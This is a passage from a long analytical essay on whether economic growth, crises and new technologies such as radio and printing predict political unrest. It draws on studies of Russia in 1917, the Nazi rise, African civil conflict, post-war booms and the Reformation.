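Cheap newspapers and rising literacy therefore helped Marxism spread, but they do not explain its victory. The Mensheviks had newspapers too, and they followed Marx's theory more closely, since most of them thought Russia was not ready for socialism. The Bolsheviks won over soldiers by offering to end the war. They had few supporters in the villages, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *The Peasant Revolution*, so the day after taking power Lenin issued a decree that turned the landed estates over to local committees. The decree largely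 adopted the programme of the Socialist Revolutionaries, the main peasant party. In elections to a new assembly that November, the Bolsheviks still won only about a quarter of the vote, far behind the Socialist Revolutionaries, and Lenin closed the assembly after a single meeting.

The workers who supported the Bolsheviks also fit Marx's theory badly. According to Haimson's Menshevik sources, many were former peasants new to factory life, and they worked in industries that were hiring, so machines had not taken their jobs.

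### Industry or defeat?

The timing of the strikes does not suggest that hardship caused by machines drove them. Workers were quiet in the slump after 1907 and struck in the boom that followed, much as Swedish workers did when electricity arrived. Both revolutions, however, came during wars that Russia was losing.

Comparing Russia with other countries in the same wars helps to separate the effects of industrialisation from those of defeat. Japan had about the same income per head as Russia in the 1860s and grew at a similar rate. It won the war of 1904–1905 and had no revolution, although there were riots in Tokyo over the peace terms. Britain and France were much more industrial than Russia and won in 1918. Britain faced a rising in Dublin in 1916, and in 1917 soldiers in about half of the French army's divisions refused to attack, but both governments survived. Germany was at least as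 industrial as France, but it lost, and its monarchy fell in November 1918 after sailors mutinied at Kiel. Austria-Hungary also lost, and broke up.

In these cases, military defeat predicts revolution much better than the level of industry does. But Russia fought badly partly because it had too little industry. In 1915 its army ran short of shells and even rifles, and its railways could not supply both the front and the cities. The revolution's strikers came from the factories, but more factories and railways might have helped the monarchy survive the war.

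## Radio, economic crisis and the Nazi rise to power

Germany had the factories and railways that Russia lacked, but its political order still collapsed in 1918 and again in 1933. The second collapse brought the Nazis to power. Many people assume that radio helped them, because they were highly skilled propagandists and rose in the decade when radio reached ordinary homes.

### From defeat to dictatorship

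After the Kaiser abdicated in November 1918, the Social Democrats set up a republic, later called the Weimar Republic after the town where an assembly wrote its constitution. The new government used irregular troops to crush a communist rising in Berlin in January 1919. That June it signed the Treaty of Versailles, which took territory from Germany and made it pay reparations. The government covered its deficits by printing money, and by November 1923 a US dollar cost 4.2 trillion marks. That month Adolf Hitler, the leader of a small Munich party called the National Socialists, tried to seize power in Bavaria. The police stopped him and a court sent him to prison.

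Germany then had about five fairly calm years, thanks to a new currency and American loans. The calm ended when the loans dried up and world trade collapsed. German industrial output fell by 40 per cent, a slump that only the United States matched among the major industrial countries, according to *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* by Doerr, Gissler and colleagues. By 1933 about six million people, a third of the workforce, were unemployed. Heinrich Brüning, who became chancellor in March 1930, had no majority for his budget and governed through emergency decrees signed by the president.

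| Election | Nazi vote | Main events since the previous election | Political content of radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | 2.6% | Economic recovery | Very little |
| September 1930 | 18.3% | Start of the depression, first austerity decree | For the government |
| July 1932 | 37.3% | Bank failures, deeper austerity | Mostly for the government |
| November 1932 | 33.1% | Austerity eased, first signs of recovery | Mostly for the government |
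| March 1933 | 43.9% | Hitler appointed chancellor | For the Nazis |

These elections were violent, so they involved disorder as well as votes for a radical movement. The SA, the Nazis' private army, fought Communists in the streets, and in July 1932 a Nazi march through Altona, near Hamburg, ended with 18 people dead.

President Paul von Hindenburg refused to make Hitler chancellor in August 1932. In January 1933 the former chancellor Franz von Papen persuaded him that conservative ministers could keep Hitler under control, and Hindenburg appointed Hitler on 30 January. After a fire gutted the parliament building four weeks later, the government suspended civil liberties and arrested thousands of Communists. The Nazis still fell short of a majority in the March election and needed conservative allies. Later that month parliament passed a law that let Hitler rule without it, and by July the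 Nazis were the only legal party.

### Radio under the republic and under Hitler

The main study of radio's influence is *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), by Maja Adena, Ruben Enikolopov and colleagues. The researchers used signal strength as a natural experiment, because people who bought radios differed from those who did not, and comparing how the two groups voted would prove little about radio's effect. They used the position and power of the transmitters, and the terrain between the transmitters and each place, to predict how well that place could receive broadcasts.

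German radio carried almost no politics until 1929, when the government introduced pro-government political news. The Nazis got hardly any airtime, and from then on their vote grew more slowly in places with good reception than in places without it. After 30 January 1933, Hitler's government controlled the same transmitters and filled them with its own speeches and rallies. By the March election five weeks later, this had reversed the effect. Radio propaganda later helped the party recruit members and encouraged people to denounce Jews to the authorities. It worked best in places with a long history of anti-Semitism and had the opposite effect in places with little such history.

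The reversal is good evidence that broadcasts caused the change. If places with good reception had simply been more liberal or more urban, they would probably have resisted the Nazis in March 1933 as they had before. But the spring of 1933 was also a time of terror. If the SA was more active near transmitters, intimidation could explain some of radio's apparent effect in March.

These results rule out radio as the cause of the Nazis' electoral breakthrough. The party's share of the vote rose from 2.6 to 37.3 per cent while broadcasting worked against it, and would probably have risen faster without radio. In Italy, the Fascists had come to power in 1922, two years before the country's first regular radio broadcasts.

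The results also show why it is hard to say whether a communication technology is good or bad for public order. A study that averaged all the German elections together might find that radio made no difference, because its effects before and after the Nazis gained control of it in January 1933 would partly cancel out. Print in the 1640s was controlled by many competing printers, so nobody could take it over in a day. The German government had centralised broadcasting, and Papen's government tightened state control further in 1932. This kept the Nazis off the air while they were in opposition, but whoever took over the government would control every station at once. A rule that protects a democracy from outsiders can therefore make things worse once an outsider is in office.

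### Father Coughlin's broadcasts

American stations were mostly private, and a popular speaker could buy time on them. Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, became one of the most influential men in the country by doing so, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Charles E. Coughlin*. He first supported President Franklin Roosevelt, then turned against him. His programmes mixed attacks on bankers with anti-Semitism and sympathy for fascism. About 30 million people listened each week, nearly a quarter of the population.

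Wang (2021), in *Media, pulpit, and populist persuasion*, found that exposure to Coughlin's broadcasts reduced Roosevelt's share of the vote in the 1936 presidential election, especially among Catholics. Like the German study, it relies on differences in signal strength created by the landscape. One standard deviation more exposure reduced Roosevelt's share by about two percentage points, according to *Tianyi Wang*, a ScienceNews profile of the economist. Places with more exposure were also more likely to form a branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation, and bought fewer war bonds during the Second World War.

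Wang told the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast* that Coughlin had a persuasion rate of about 28 per cent, compared with about 11 per cent in an earlier study of Fox News. A persuasion rate is usually the share of the audience that a message wins over, leaving out those who already agreed. If voters listened as often as other Americans, a rate of 28 per cent among 23 per cent of them would have cost Roosevelt

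0.28 × 0.23 ≈ 6 per cent of his supporters,

or about four points of the national vote. He won by 24 points. Coughlin's own candidate, William Lemke, got less than 2 per cent, so Coughlin was much better at turning people against the president than at building a party. Broadcasters adopted a code in 1939 that restricted the sale of time to controversial speakers, and he was off the air by the following year.

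In the United States, private ownership of radio gave an extremist the airtime that the German republic had denied the Nazis, yet American democracy was never close to falling. The German and American studies both find that radio shifted the vote by a few percentage points at most in a typical place. A shift that size could decide a close election, but it could not by itself win a movement a third of the electorate.

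### Failing banks

The economic collapse is the obvious possible cause of the Nazis' rise. Because it hit the whole of Germany, researchers have looked for places that it hit unusually hard for reasons unrelated to their politics. Doerr and colleagues used the failure of Danatbank, the country's second-largest bank. In May 1931 a large Austrian bank failed, and foreign depositors began to pull their money out of Germany. Nordwolle, a textile company that had hidden its losses in a Dutch shell company, then collapsed. It owed Danatbank the equivalent of 80 per cent of the bank's equity. Danatbank closed in July, and a general run on German banks followed.

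The study covers 209 cities with nearly 20 million inhabitants. It counts a city as exposed if it had a Danatbank branch or if local firms connected to the bank held an above-average share of business assets, which was true of 46 per cent of the cities. The main estimate comes from

change in Nazi vote share = α + β × exposure + city controls + regional effect

where exposure is 1 or 0 and the change runs from September 1930 to July 1932. The value of β was 2.9 percentage points, against an average gain of 17.2. Incomes also fell 7.8 points further in exposed cities than in others. Exposure did not predict the Nazi vote in any election before the bank failed, including that of 1930, which makes it unlikely that Doerr and colleagues simply picked out cities already moving to the right.

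Dresdner Bank failed in the same month and did about as much economic damage to the cities that depended on it, but the Nazi vote there did not rise in the same way. This was probably because people blamed Danatbank's failure on its Jewish manager, Jakob Goldschmidt. Newspapers wrote about him far more than about the heads of the other banks, and Nazi papers portrayed him as the man who had ruined Germany. In cities that had persecuted Jews in earlier centuries or voted for anti-Semitic parties before 1914, Danatbank's presence added about 6 points to the Nazi gain. The party spread this message without radio, through its local papers and meetings, even though the government had banned its national press for much of the crisis.

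The average effect was small next to the party's total gain. If 46 per cent of cities gained an extra 2.9 points, Danatbank accounts for about 1.3 of the 17.2 points, or 8 per cent. This estimate excludes any effect the banking crisis had on all cities alike, which a comparison between cities cannot measure. That shared effect may have been much larger, since most of the fall in the production of durable goods came after the crisis began.

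### Austerity

Brüning responded to the slump by trying to balance the budget. He cut spending, civil service pay and unemployment relief, and raised taxes. He also hoped that visible suffering would persuade foreign governments to end reparations. Between 1930 and 1932 real spending fell by 8 per cent in the German states and by 14 per cent at the national level, and Germans called Brüning the Hunger Chancellor.

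In *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (2021), Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues compared spending cuts in 98 cities and tax rises in about a thousand districts with votes in the four elections from 1930 to 1933. The Nazis did better where cuts were deeper. *Fiscal austerity and the rise of the Nazis* (2020), the team's shorter account, reports an effect of two to five percentage points for each standard deviation of austerity.

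A city in deep trouble might have cut its budget and turned to the Nazis for the same underlying reason. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable based on how much of each city's money had come from the national government in 1929, before the cuts. If local revenue stayed constant, then

fall in city spending = share of spending funded nationally × cut in national funding

If national funding fell by 25 per cent, a city that relied on it for 40 per cent of its spending would lose 10 per cent of its budget, while a city that relied on it for 10 per cent would lose only 2.5 per cent. These differences in reliance were not a response to the depression. Estimates based on them were somewhat larger than the simple estimates, but much less precise. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they compared neighbouring districts on opposite sides of a state border, which had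 similar economies but different fiscal policies.

Cuts to health and housing mattered most. Death rates and Nazi support both rose more where health spending fell further. When Galofré-Vilà and colleagues added death rates to their model, the estimated effect of health spending shrank by about a third, which suggests that some of austerity's effect came through illness and early death. In December 1931, days after Brüning's last decree, Hitler published a pamphlet predicting that "this emergency decree will help my party to victory".

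The study finds that the Nazi votes linked to austerity came mostly from Brüning's own Centre Party, which is hard to reconcile with the national figures. The Centre, which had a loyal Catholic following, won 11.8 per cent in 1930 and slightly more in July 1932, while the Nazis gained 19 points. Most of the Nazis' new votes must have come from elsewhere, and the parties that collapsed in these years were the Protestant middle-class ones. The Centre may have lost votes because of austerity in particular cities, but it made up for them in others.

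Bank failures and austerity can explain little of the Nazis' first breakthrough. The party gained almost 16 percentage points in September 1930, only two months after Brüning's first decree and ten months before Danatbank closed. Voters may have been reacting to what the decree promised, as the economic historian Peter Temin argues, and the depression had already begun. Both studies measure how the vote changed after that election, when the Nazis were already the second-largest party in parliament.

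### Who voted for the Nazis, and who joined

Job losses to machines do not explain the Nazi rise to power. Machines played little part in the unemployment of the early 1930s. Output fell by 40 per cent, whereas it should have held up if machines had been replacing workers. The unemployed were also more likely to vote Communist than Nazi. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues think the Nazis appealed most to people slightly better off, such as shopkeepers and officials, who still had something to lose from higher taxes and lower pay.

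The state-strain channel fits much better. Cities, states and the national government could not borrow abroad after 1930, so they cut relief just when more people needed it. Brüning also bypassed parliament by ruling by decree, which accustomed Germans to government without it. Charles I and Louis XVI had no sitting assembly to bypass and had to call one when their credit ran out.

Local clubs helped the Nazi Party turn discontent into membership. In *Bowling for Fascism* (2017), Shanker Satyanath, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth counted the choirs, bowling clubs, animal breeders' associations, veterans' associations and other clubs in more than 200 German towns. People joined the party faster in towns with more clubs per head. Club members could bring in friends they already trusted, and a respected local choirmaster could make the party look respectable. The link was weaker in German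 states with stable governments. Using the same membership records, Galofré-Vilà and colleagues found that austerity also drove people to join.

In Germany, the habits of cooperation that people learned in clubs made it easier to organise against democracy, although many political scientists think clubs protect democracy by teaching those habits. Many Nazi recruits probably came to the movement through people they knew, much as the labourers of 1830 heard about riots mainly by word of mouth.

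### Extremism in 28 countries

Germany's history may be a poor guide to other countries. In *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s*, de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke (2013) collected the results of 171 elections in 28 countries between 1919 and 1939. They measured the vote for communist and far-right parties that wanted to replace the political system. On average, these parties' combined share rose from under 4 per cent in the last election before the depression to a later peak of almost 11 per cent.

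The far-right vote had little consistent link to economic growth over a single year, but it tended to rise after three years of poor growth. In countries where far-right parties already had support, a fall of about 13 percentage points in three-year growth was associated with a rise of 1.75 points in their vote. The German economy grew by 18 per cent in the three years to 1928 and shrank by about 16 per cent in the three years to 1932. In the simplest version of the model, a change of that size would add 4.7 points to the far-right vote, but the actual rise was about 40 points.

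The model explains more of the German rise when it includes a country's political history. In countries that had not been democracies before 1914, a slump as severe as Germany's added 7.8 points to the far-right vote. This is about 40 per cent of the rise in Germany if two other right-wing parties are counted alongside the Nazis, since their losses offset much of the Nazis' gain. In countries that had been democracies before 1914, economic growth had about a seventh as much effect, and De Bromhead and colleagues estimate that the far-right vote rose by less than 1.5 points after 1929.

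Defeat in the First World War also mattered. After 1929, the far right gained more than 8 points in countries that had lost, even excluding Germany, and 2.5 points in those that had won or stayed neutral. This difference appeared only after the depression began, so defeat seems to have left a grievance that the far right could exploit once times were hard. Russia's revolutions also came during wars it was losing, but there the collapse was immediate.

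Although the depression was a crisis of capitalism, Communists gained little from it in most countries. From 1928 Moscow ordered Communist parties to treat Social Democrats as their main enemy, which divided the left. Fascists, meanwhile, promised to put people back to work.

The study does not measure technology directly, and its nearest equivalent, the share of people living in towns, had no consistent effect on the far-right vote. If modern life had produced fascism, the more urban countries should have been more vulnerable. The findings on history are less certain than they look, because the old democracies also tended to be richer and to have been on the winning side in the war, and these advantages are difficult to separate with only 28 countries. Some important cases also do not fit, such as Italy, which had been on the winning side but whose democracy fell seven years before the depression.

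### Polanyi's double movement

Karl Polanyi, a Hungarian economic thinker who had left Vienna in 1933 as the far right gained ground there, thought such comparisons started too late. In *The Great Transformation* (1944) he traced fascism to the nineteenth-century attempt to let markets govern society. A market economy requires people to buy and sell labour, land and money like other goods. But labour is people's lives and land is where they live, so a sharp fall in prices can destroy a community even when the market is working as intended.

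Polanyi argued that people always try to protect themselves from markets. Workers formed unions, farmers and manufacturers demanded tariffs, and governments passed factory laws. He called the spread of markets and the resistance to it a "double movement". The gold standard made the conflict worse, because it fixed each currency to gold and forced governments to accept falling wages and prices when money flowed abroad. By the 1930s, he thought, business and labour had reached a deadlock, which fascism broke by saving the economy and abolishing democracy.

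Rabinowitz's *Defensive Nationalism* (2023), a work of political science, adapts this argument to the present. Polanyi treated the late nineteenth century as unique and gave no general reason why the cycle should return. Rabinowitz takes one from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who saw new technology as the driving force of capitalism. Railways and the telegraph connected markets from the 1860s, and jet aircraft and computers did so again from the 1960s. Each time, goods, money, migrants and news crossed borders more easily, which brought financial crises, inequality and fear of foreigners. Politicians used these fears to build what Rabinowitz calls defensive nationalism, a revolt against liberalism and globalisation in the name of the nation, which has left-wing and right-wing forms.

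The events of 1931 partly support this account. News of a bank failure in Vienna could set off withdrawals from Berlin within weeks because telegraphs and international banking connected both cities to lenders in London and New York. Germany could not have had such a crisis in 1831. But the technologies that Rabinowitz describes had been in use for more than half a century by 1931, and every industrial country felt their effects. The theory also attributes both the progressive movement in the United States and fascism in Europe to the same pressures. A theory that nearly any strong political reaction would confirm cannot predict whether a country will pass an unemployment insurance law or become a dictatorship.

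### The democracies that held

The United States is the best test of whether these technologies bred fascism, because its depression was as deep as Germany's and it had more cars, radios and electrical machinery per person. If they did, fascism should have come to America first. About a quarter of American workers had no job in 1933. There was some unrest, and in 1932 the army drove thousands of protesting veterans out of Washington and burned their camp. But that November the Socialist and Communist candidates for president together won less than 3 per cent of the vote, and the country changed direction by electing Roosevelt. He took the dollar off gold, insured bank deposits and created public jobs. Polanyi saw these policies as part of the same protective reaction that took the form of fascism elsewhere.

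Britain had a milder slump, though unemployment was already high when it began. Its government also chose austerity. In 1931 it cut unemployment benefit by 10 per cent, and when it cut naval pay, sailors of the Atlantic Fleet refused to put to sea. A few weeks later, voters gave that government 554 of the 615 seats in the House of Commons. Oswald Mosley's British Union of Fascists, founded in 1932, never won a seat. Spending cuts evidently do not radicalise every electorate. Britain also left the gold standard in September 1931, which let interest rates fall and shortened the slump, while Brüning continued austerity in Germany.

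The electoral system probably helped to keep extremists out of the British parliament, since a small party with thinly spread support wins few constituencies. De Bromhead and colleagues find that extremist parties won fewer seats where they needed a larger share of the vote to enter parliament. But such rules protect a democracy only while extremist parties are small. With 37 per cent of the vote and its rivals divided, the Nazi Party might have won more seats under British rules than under German ones.

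Scandinavian governments gained time by making deals. On 30 January 1933, the day Hitler became chancellor, Danish Social Democrats agreed with a farmers' party to combine a devaluation and help for farmers with welfare reform. Swedish Social Democrats made a similar bargain that spring, accepting higher food prices in return for public works, and Norwegians followed in 1935. These agreements kept farmers in democratic politics, whereas Protestant farmers in Germany were among the Nazis' most loyal voters. Vidkun Quisling's fascist party won about 2 per cent of the vote in Norway's 1933 election.

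Sweden is a useful case because it did not have a long democratic tradition. Its king could still force out an elected government in 1914, and women first voted in a national election in 1921. It had also been one of the most strike-prone countries in the world since electricity arrived. In May 1931 soldiers shot five people dead at a demonstration in Ådalen, in the north, during a dispute over strikebreakers. But Sweden had stayed out of the First World War, so it had no reparations to pay, no lost territory to recover and no large group of embittered veterans for a radical movement to recruit.

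Better policies might have saved the German republic too, and by the end of 1932 they were beginning to help. Papen's government had eased the cuts, the economy was starting to recover, and the Nazis had lost two million votes between July and November. The party was short of money and its leaders were quarrelling. Hindenburg could have kept Hitler out of the chancellorship for a few more months, as he had since August.

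## Whether growth and new technology predict unrest across many countries

England in the 1640s, Russia in 1917 and Germany in 1933 cannot show how often fast change leads to disorder, because historians study them for their upheavals. Economists and political scientists have therefore built samples in which quiet years count as much as violent ones, such as every year in 41 African countries or every general election in 20 rich ones. Technology is hard to measure in so many places at once, so most of these studies look at economic growth or crises instead, and only a few look at a particular invention.

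### Bad harvests and civil war in Africa

*Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti, 2004) is the best-known test of whether growth affects violence. It covers 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999. A country counted as having a civil conflict in a given year if fighting that involved its government killed at least 25 people. By that definition, there was a conflict in 27 per cent of country-years.

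War wrecks economies, so a plain correlation between poverty and fighting would prove little. Miguel and colleagues used rainfall as an instrumental variable. Farmers in the typical African country irrigated only 1 per cent of their cropland, so a dry year meant a poor harvest. When rainfall rose by a fifth, the economy grew by about one percentage point more that year. In simplified form, they then estimated

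chance of conflict = country effect + country trend + β₀ × growth this year + β₁ × growth last year

using only the part of growth that rainfall could predict. The value of β₁ was −2.55. If growth fell by 5 percentage points, the chance of conflict the next year rose by 5 × 2.55, or almost 13 points, which is nearly half of the usual 27 per cent.

The margin of error is wide, from about 2 to 24 points. Rainfall also predicted growth rather poorly. The F-statistic, the usual measure of an instrument's strength, was 4.5, and researchers generally want at least 10. Without rainfall as an instrument, the analysis found almost no link between growth and conflict.

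Miguel and colleagues expected democracies to cope better with a bad year, as Huntington's emphasis on institutions would suggest, but bad years had about the same effect in more and less democratic countries. This is weak evidence against Huntington, because only 15 per cent of the sample counted as democratic and few of those governments had strong institutions.

### The dispute over rain

The main challenge came from Ciccone (2011), a comment that shares the original paper's title, *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*. Miguel and colleagues had measured changes in rainfall from one year to the next, but rainfall tends to return to its average. Suppose a country gets 1,000 millimetres of rain, then 1,200, then 1,000 again. Rainfall falls by 17 per cent in the third year, although there is no drought. If a conflict follows, it will look like the result of dry weather, even though the only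 unusual year was a wet one.

Ciccone worked out how far this could mislead. Let α₀, α₁ and α₂ be the true effects on conflict of rainfall this year, last year and the year before. A study that uses only changes in rainfall will then estimate the effect of last year's change as

b = (α₀ + α₁ − 2α₂) ÷ 3

If drought has no effect, α₀ and α₁ are zero. If heavy rain two years earlier raises the risk of conflict, α₂ might be 0.09. Then b is −0.06, which wrongly suggests that falling rainfall leads to conflict. Something like this seems to have happened in the original data, where conflict was more common two years after heavy rain but not significantly more common after drought. In data extended to 2009, Ciccone found no robust link between rainfall and conflict.

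Satyanath and Miguel (2011), in *Re-examining Economics Shocks and Civil Conflict*, replied that their result held when they used rainfall levels to predict growth, and that Ciccone had given no theoretical reason to prefer levels. They also found that rainfall predicted growth less well after 2000, which may explain why the result was weaker in the newer data.

A more general problem is that rain can affect conflict without changing anyone's income, for example by washing out the roads that soldiers use. Heather Sarsons tested this in Indian districts downstream from dams, where incomes depend much less on rain. According to an account on a Harvard blog, rain still predicted conflict there. In *Rain, rain, go away*, Mellon lists 194 ways weather could break the assumption behind such studies, and considers all the studies suspect.

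### Farm prices and oil prices

World prices make a better test than rain, because a coffee grower in Uganda has no influence over them. Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2021), in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, combined 46 natural experiments on commodity prices and found no effect on armed conflict on average. But higher farm prices reduced fighting, while higher prices for oil and for minerals that armed groups can easily loot increased it.

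This helps explain why poverty leads to war. One theory is that young men join rebels when ordinary work pays badly. Another is that poor governments have weak armies and bad roads, so they cannot stop a rebellion. The African results fit both. But higher oil prices increase fighting even though they give a government more money for soldiers. Oil employs few people and earns a great deal for whoever controls it, whereas farming employs many, so good crop prices give potential fighters a reason to stay at home. Extra income seems to reduce fighting mainly when it reaches much of the population.

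The finding on farm prices also holds for full-scale civil wars, those with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year, according to *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War* (Ciccone 2025). In 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007, a rise of one standard deviation in farm export prices cut the risk that a civil war would start by about 30 per cent. In the African data of Miguel and colleagues, a war of this size began in about 4 per cent of the years that followed a year without one, so a 30 per cent cut would bring the risk to just under 3 per cent. These wars had seemed to be an exception, which Ciccone traced to how an earlier study had built its price index. The index weighted each crop by its recent share of a country's exports, so it could change for political reasons, for example if farmers grew less coffee because they expected a war. Ciccone used fixed weights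 instead.

Ciccone reached a similar conclusion from prices, even though he had rejected the evidence from rainfall. The result still depends on the choice of index, and the data end in 2007.

In poor countries, civil war tends to follow bad economic years, the opposite of what a simple version of Olson's thesis predicts. But Olson was writing about growth that lasts long enough to move people from one class to another, and a single good harvest does that for very few people. Incomes per head in the 41 African countries shrank by about half a per cent a year on average, so the sample contains few long booms. A fairer test of his thesis would use countries that grew fast for decades.

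### The post-war boom

The fastest sustained growth up to that time began after the Second World War. Between 1950 and 1973, income per head grew by about 4 per cent a year in Western Europe, roughly three times its rate in 1870–1913, and by about 8 per cent a year in Japan. In an average year, Japanese incomes rose by as much as English productivity had in the four decades before the Long Parliament. Regular television broadcasts began in Japan in 1953, and by the mid-1960s about nine in ten households had a set. South Korea and Taiwan started to catch up in the 1960s.

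| | Period | Growth in income per head | Main disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 1950–1973 | 2.5 times | Northern Ireland from 1969, France in 1958–1962 and 1968 |
| Japan | 1950–1973 | 6 times | Protests of 1960, student revolts of 1968–1969 |
| South Korea | 1960–1990 | About 7 times | Gwangju rising of 1980, protests of 1987 |
| Taiwan | 1960–1990 | Nearly 7 times | Kaohsiung clashes of 1979 |

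These countries still had disorder. The worst in Western Europe was in Northern Ireland, where political violence killed more than 900 people between 1969 and the end of 1973, out of a population of about 1.5 million. That dispute was about discrimination against Catholics and whether the region should belong to Britain or Ireland, and is hard to blame on rapid growth. In France, a revolt by settlers and army officers in Algeria brought down the Fourth Republic in 1958. In 1968 students fought the police in Paris and at least seven million workers went on strike. Only a few people died, and that June voters gave President Charles de Gaulle's party and its allies a large majority. Left-wing and right-wing terrorists killed several hundred people in Italy and West Germany, but mostly after 1973, when growth had slowed.

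In Japan, hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated in 1960 against a security treaty with the United States. A student died, the prime minister resigned, and that autumn a young nationalist stabbed the leader of the Socialist Party to death on stage. The next prime minister, Hayato Ikeda, promised to double the national income within ten years, partly to draw attention away from the treaty. His party won the election in November. Ikeda evidently thought growth would calm politics, as did the American officials Olson had criticized.

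South Korea fits Olson's and Huntington's arguments better. Its boom came largely under military rule, which gave the growing numbers of students, factory workers and city residents no lawful way to change the government. In May 1980 soldiers killed around 200 people, by official counts, while putting down an uprising in Gwangju. The economy shrank that year, for the first time since the boom began. But the largest protests came in June 1987, when the economy was growing by more than 10 per cent a year, and they forced the government to accept direct presidential elections. Taiwan was calmer. Its government had killed many thousands of people in 1947, before the boom, and kept the island under martial law until 1987, so fear may explain part of the calm. Both countries had also given tenant farmers their own land around 1950, which removed the grievance that drove Russian peasants to revolt.

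Olson expected his prediction to fit poor countries best, and Greece is the closest European match. It was poorer than most of Western Europe and grew faster, at about 6 per cent a year, and army officers overthrew its elected government in 1967.

Apart from Northern Ireland, none of the places in the table had a civil war in these years, and none had a revolution like Russia's. They belong in the cell for fast change and order, though South Korea only just does. However, a list of long booms is biased too, because a country that collapses into civil war stops growing and drops off the list. Iran's economy grew nearly as fast as Japan's from the early 1960s to the mid-1970s. The boom then faltered, and the Shah fell in 1979. If his government had survived, more people might now think of Iran as an economic miracle.

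### Farmers, shopkeepers and miners

The boom is also a useful test of the displacement channel, because it ended far more livelihoods than the threshing machine did. Farming employed almost half of Japanese workers in 1950 but only about 13 per cent by 1973. In South Korea the share fell from more than 60 per cent in the early 1960s to less than 20 per cent in 1990. Tractors, fertiliser and better-paid city work also emptied villages across Western Europe.

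Some of the people affected did resist. In France, a party led by Pierre Poujade, a shopkeeper who campaigned against taxes, won nearly 12 per cent of the vote in 1956. Many of his supporters were small traders and craftsmen in declining regions who were losing out to larger firms. In 1961 French farmers blocked roads with their tractors and occupied a government office in Brittany. In Japan, the company that ran the Miike coal mine laid off more than 1,000 miners as oil replaced coal. A dispute at the mine lasted for most of 1960, and a gangster killed one of the strikers.

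None of these protests grew into anything like the Swing riots. Poujade's party lost almost all its support within three years, and the miners lost their strike. The main reason is probably that other work was easy to find, since unemployment in most of Western Europe was only 2 or 3 per cent in the 1960s. New industries nearby had probably helped keep Swedish farm labourers quiet in the same way. Governments in the 1960s also paid farmers subsidies and gave unemployed miners benefits that no labourer had in 1830.

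### Elections after financial crises

Bad years may matter in rich countries too, though they are more likely to affect elections than to cause civil wars. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) uses the results of 827 parliamentary elections in 20 rich countries between 1870 and 2014, along with the dates of 103 banking crises. Its figures for extremist parties begin in 1919 because earlier parties are too hard to classify.

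On average, far-right parties won about 6 per cent of the vote in the five years before a crisis and about 10 per cent in the five years after it. The far left gained little. To allow for lasting differences between countries, Funke and colleagues estimated

far-right vote share = α + β × post-crisis + country effect

where post-crisis is 1 in the five years after a crisis and otherwise 0. They also controlled for growth and inflation. The value of β was 4.9 percentage points for the whole period and 3.8 points after 1950. For 1919–1938 it was 4.5 points, but too imprecise to rule out zero, partly because the interwar rise came largely from Germany and Italy. Most of the political effects had faded within ten years.

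Ordinary recessions and very deep slumps without a banking crisis had little or no effect, so hardship alone cannot explain the far right's gains. In *The political aftermath of financial crises*, Funke and colleagues suggest that voters forgive a slump caused by a war or an oil shock but attribute a banking crisis to greed and favouritism, especially when the state rescues the banks. The Nazis' gains from the failure of Danatbank in 1931, which many Germans blamed on its manager, fit this explanation.

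Street unrest also increased. The average number of general strikes, violent riots and anti-government demonstrations rose from about 1.2 a year before a crisis to just under 3 a year after it. Demonstrations nearly tripled and riots doubled. But when Funke and colleagues analysed the interwar and post-1950 periods separately and allowed for long-run trends, they found a clear increase in riots only between the wars. After 1950 the estimated effect on riots was close to zero, though demonstrations still became more common.

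This study has no natural experiment. Governments that let banks lend recklessly may also lose voters' trust for other reasons, and the comparison cannot separate the two. The far-right category is also broad. After 1950 it includes parties such as the UK Independence Party, which wanted to leave the European Union but not to abolish elections. Many of the post-war gains went to parties like this, so those gains are poor evidence that crises create radical movements.

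Investment in a new technology can cause a financial crisis, but most of the crises in the sample had other causes, such as falling property prices or bad government policy. In 1873 the American bank Jay Cooke & Company failed because it could not sell enough bonds for a new railway, and a panic followed.

### Printing and the Reformation

The studies of printing in early modern Europe measure a technology directly. Johannes Gutenberg developed his press in Mainz around 1450, and by 1500 about 60 of Europe's 100 largest cities had a printing press. In 1517 Martin Luther attacked the Catholic Church's sale of indulgences, which were supposed to reduce the punishment for sins. Within a generation much of Germany had become Protestant. Protestantism was a radical movement because it replaced the religious order in the places that adopted it.

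In *Printing and Protestants*, Rubin (2012) tested whether cities with a printing press by 1500 were more likely to become Protestant. He controlled for population, universities, bishops, trade links, self-government and distance from the reformers' bases in Wittenberg and Zürich. His instrumental variable was distance from Mainz, since the first printers trained there and the craft spread outwards. He estimated that a press made a city 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1530, 44 points in 1560 and 29 points in 1600. In the published version, Rubin (2014) reports an effect of at least 29 points for 1600.

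These effects are very large, but they depend entirely on the method. In the raw data, cities with presses were slightly less likely to become Protestant. Rubin attributes this to printers settling in large cities, which were otherwise less likely to convert.

In *Rethinking "Distance From"*, Zhao (2023) doubts that distance from Mainz is a sound instrument. Nearby cities resemble each other in many ways, so distance from almost any point will be correlated with something. Other researchers had used distance from Wittenberg to explain where Protestantism spread. Zhao found similar correlations using distance from other cities, and argues that Mainz has the same problem. Zhao also found that distance did little to slow Luther's ideas. Almost half of a sample of 904 editions of his pamphlets came from places more than 400 kilometres from Wittenberg, and titles printed in several cities usually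 crossed the Holy Roman Empire within a year. This weakens Rubin's method, but the speed of the pamphlets is also a sign of how useful printing was to the reformers.

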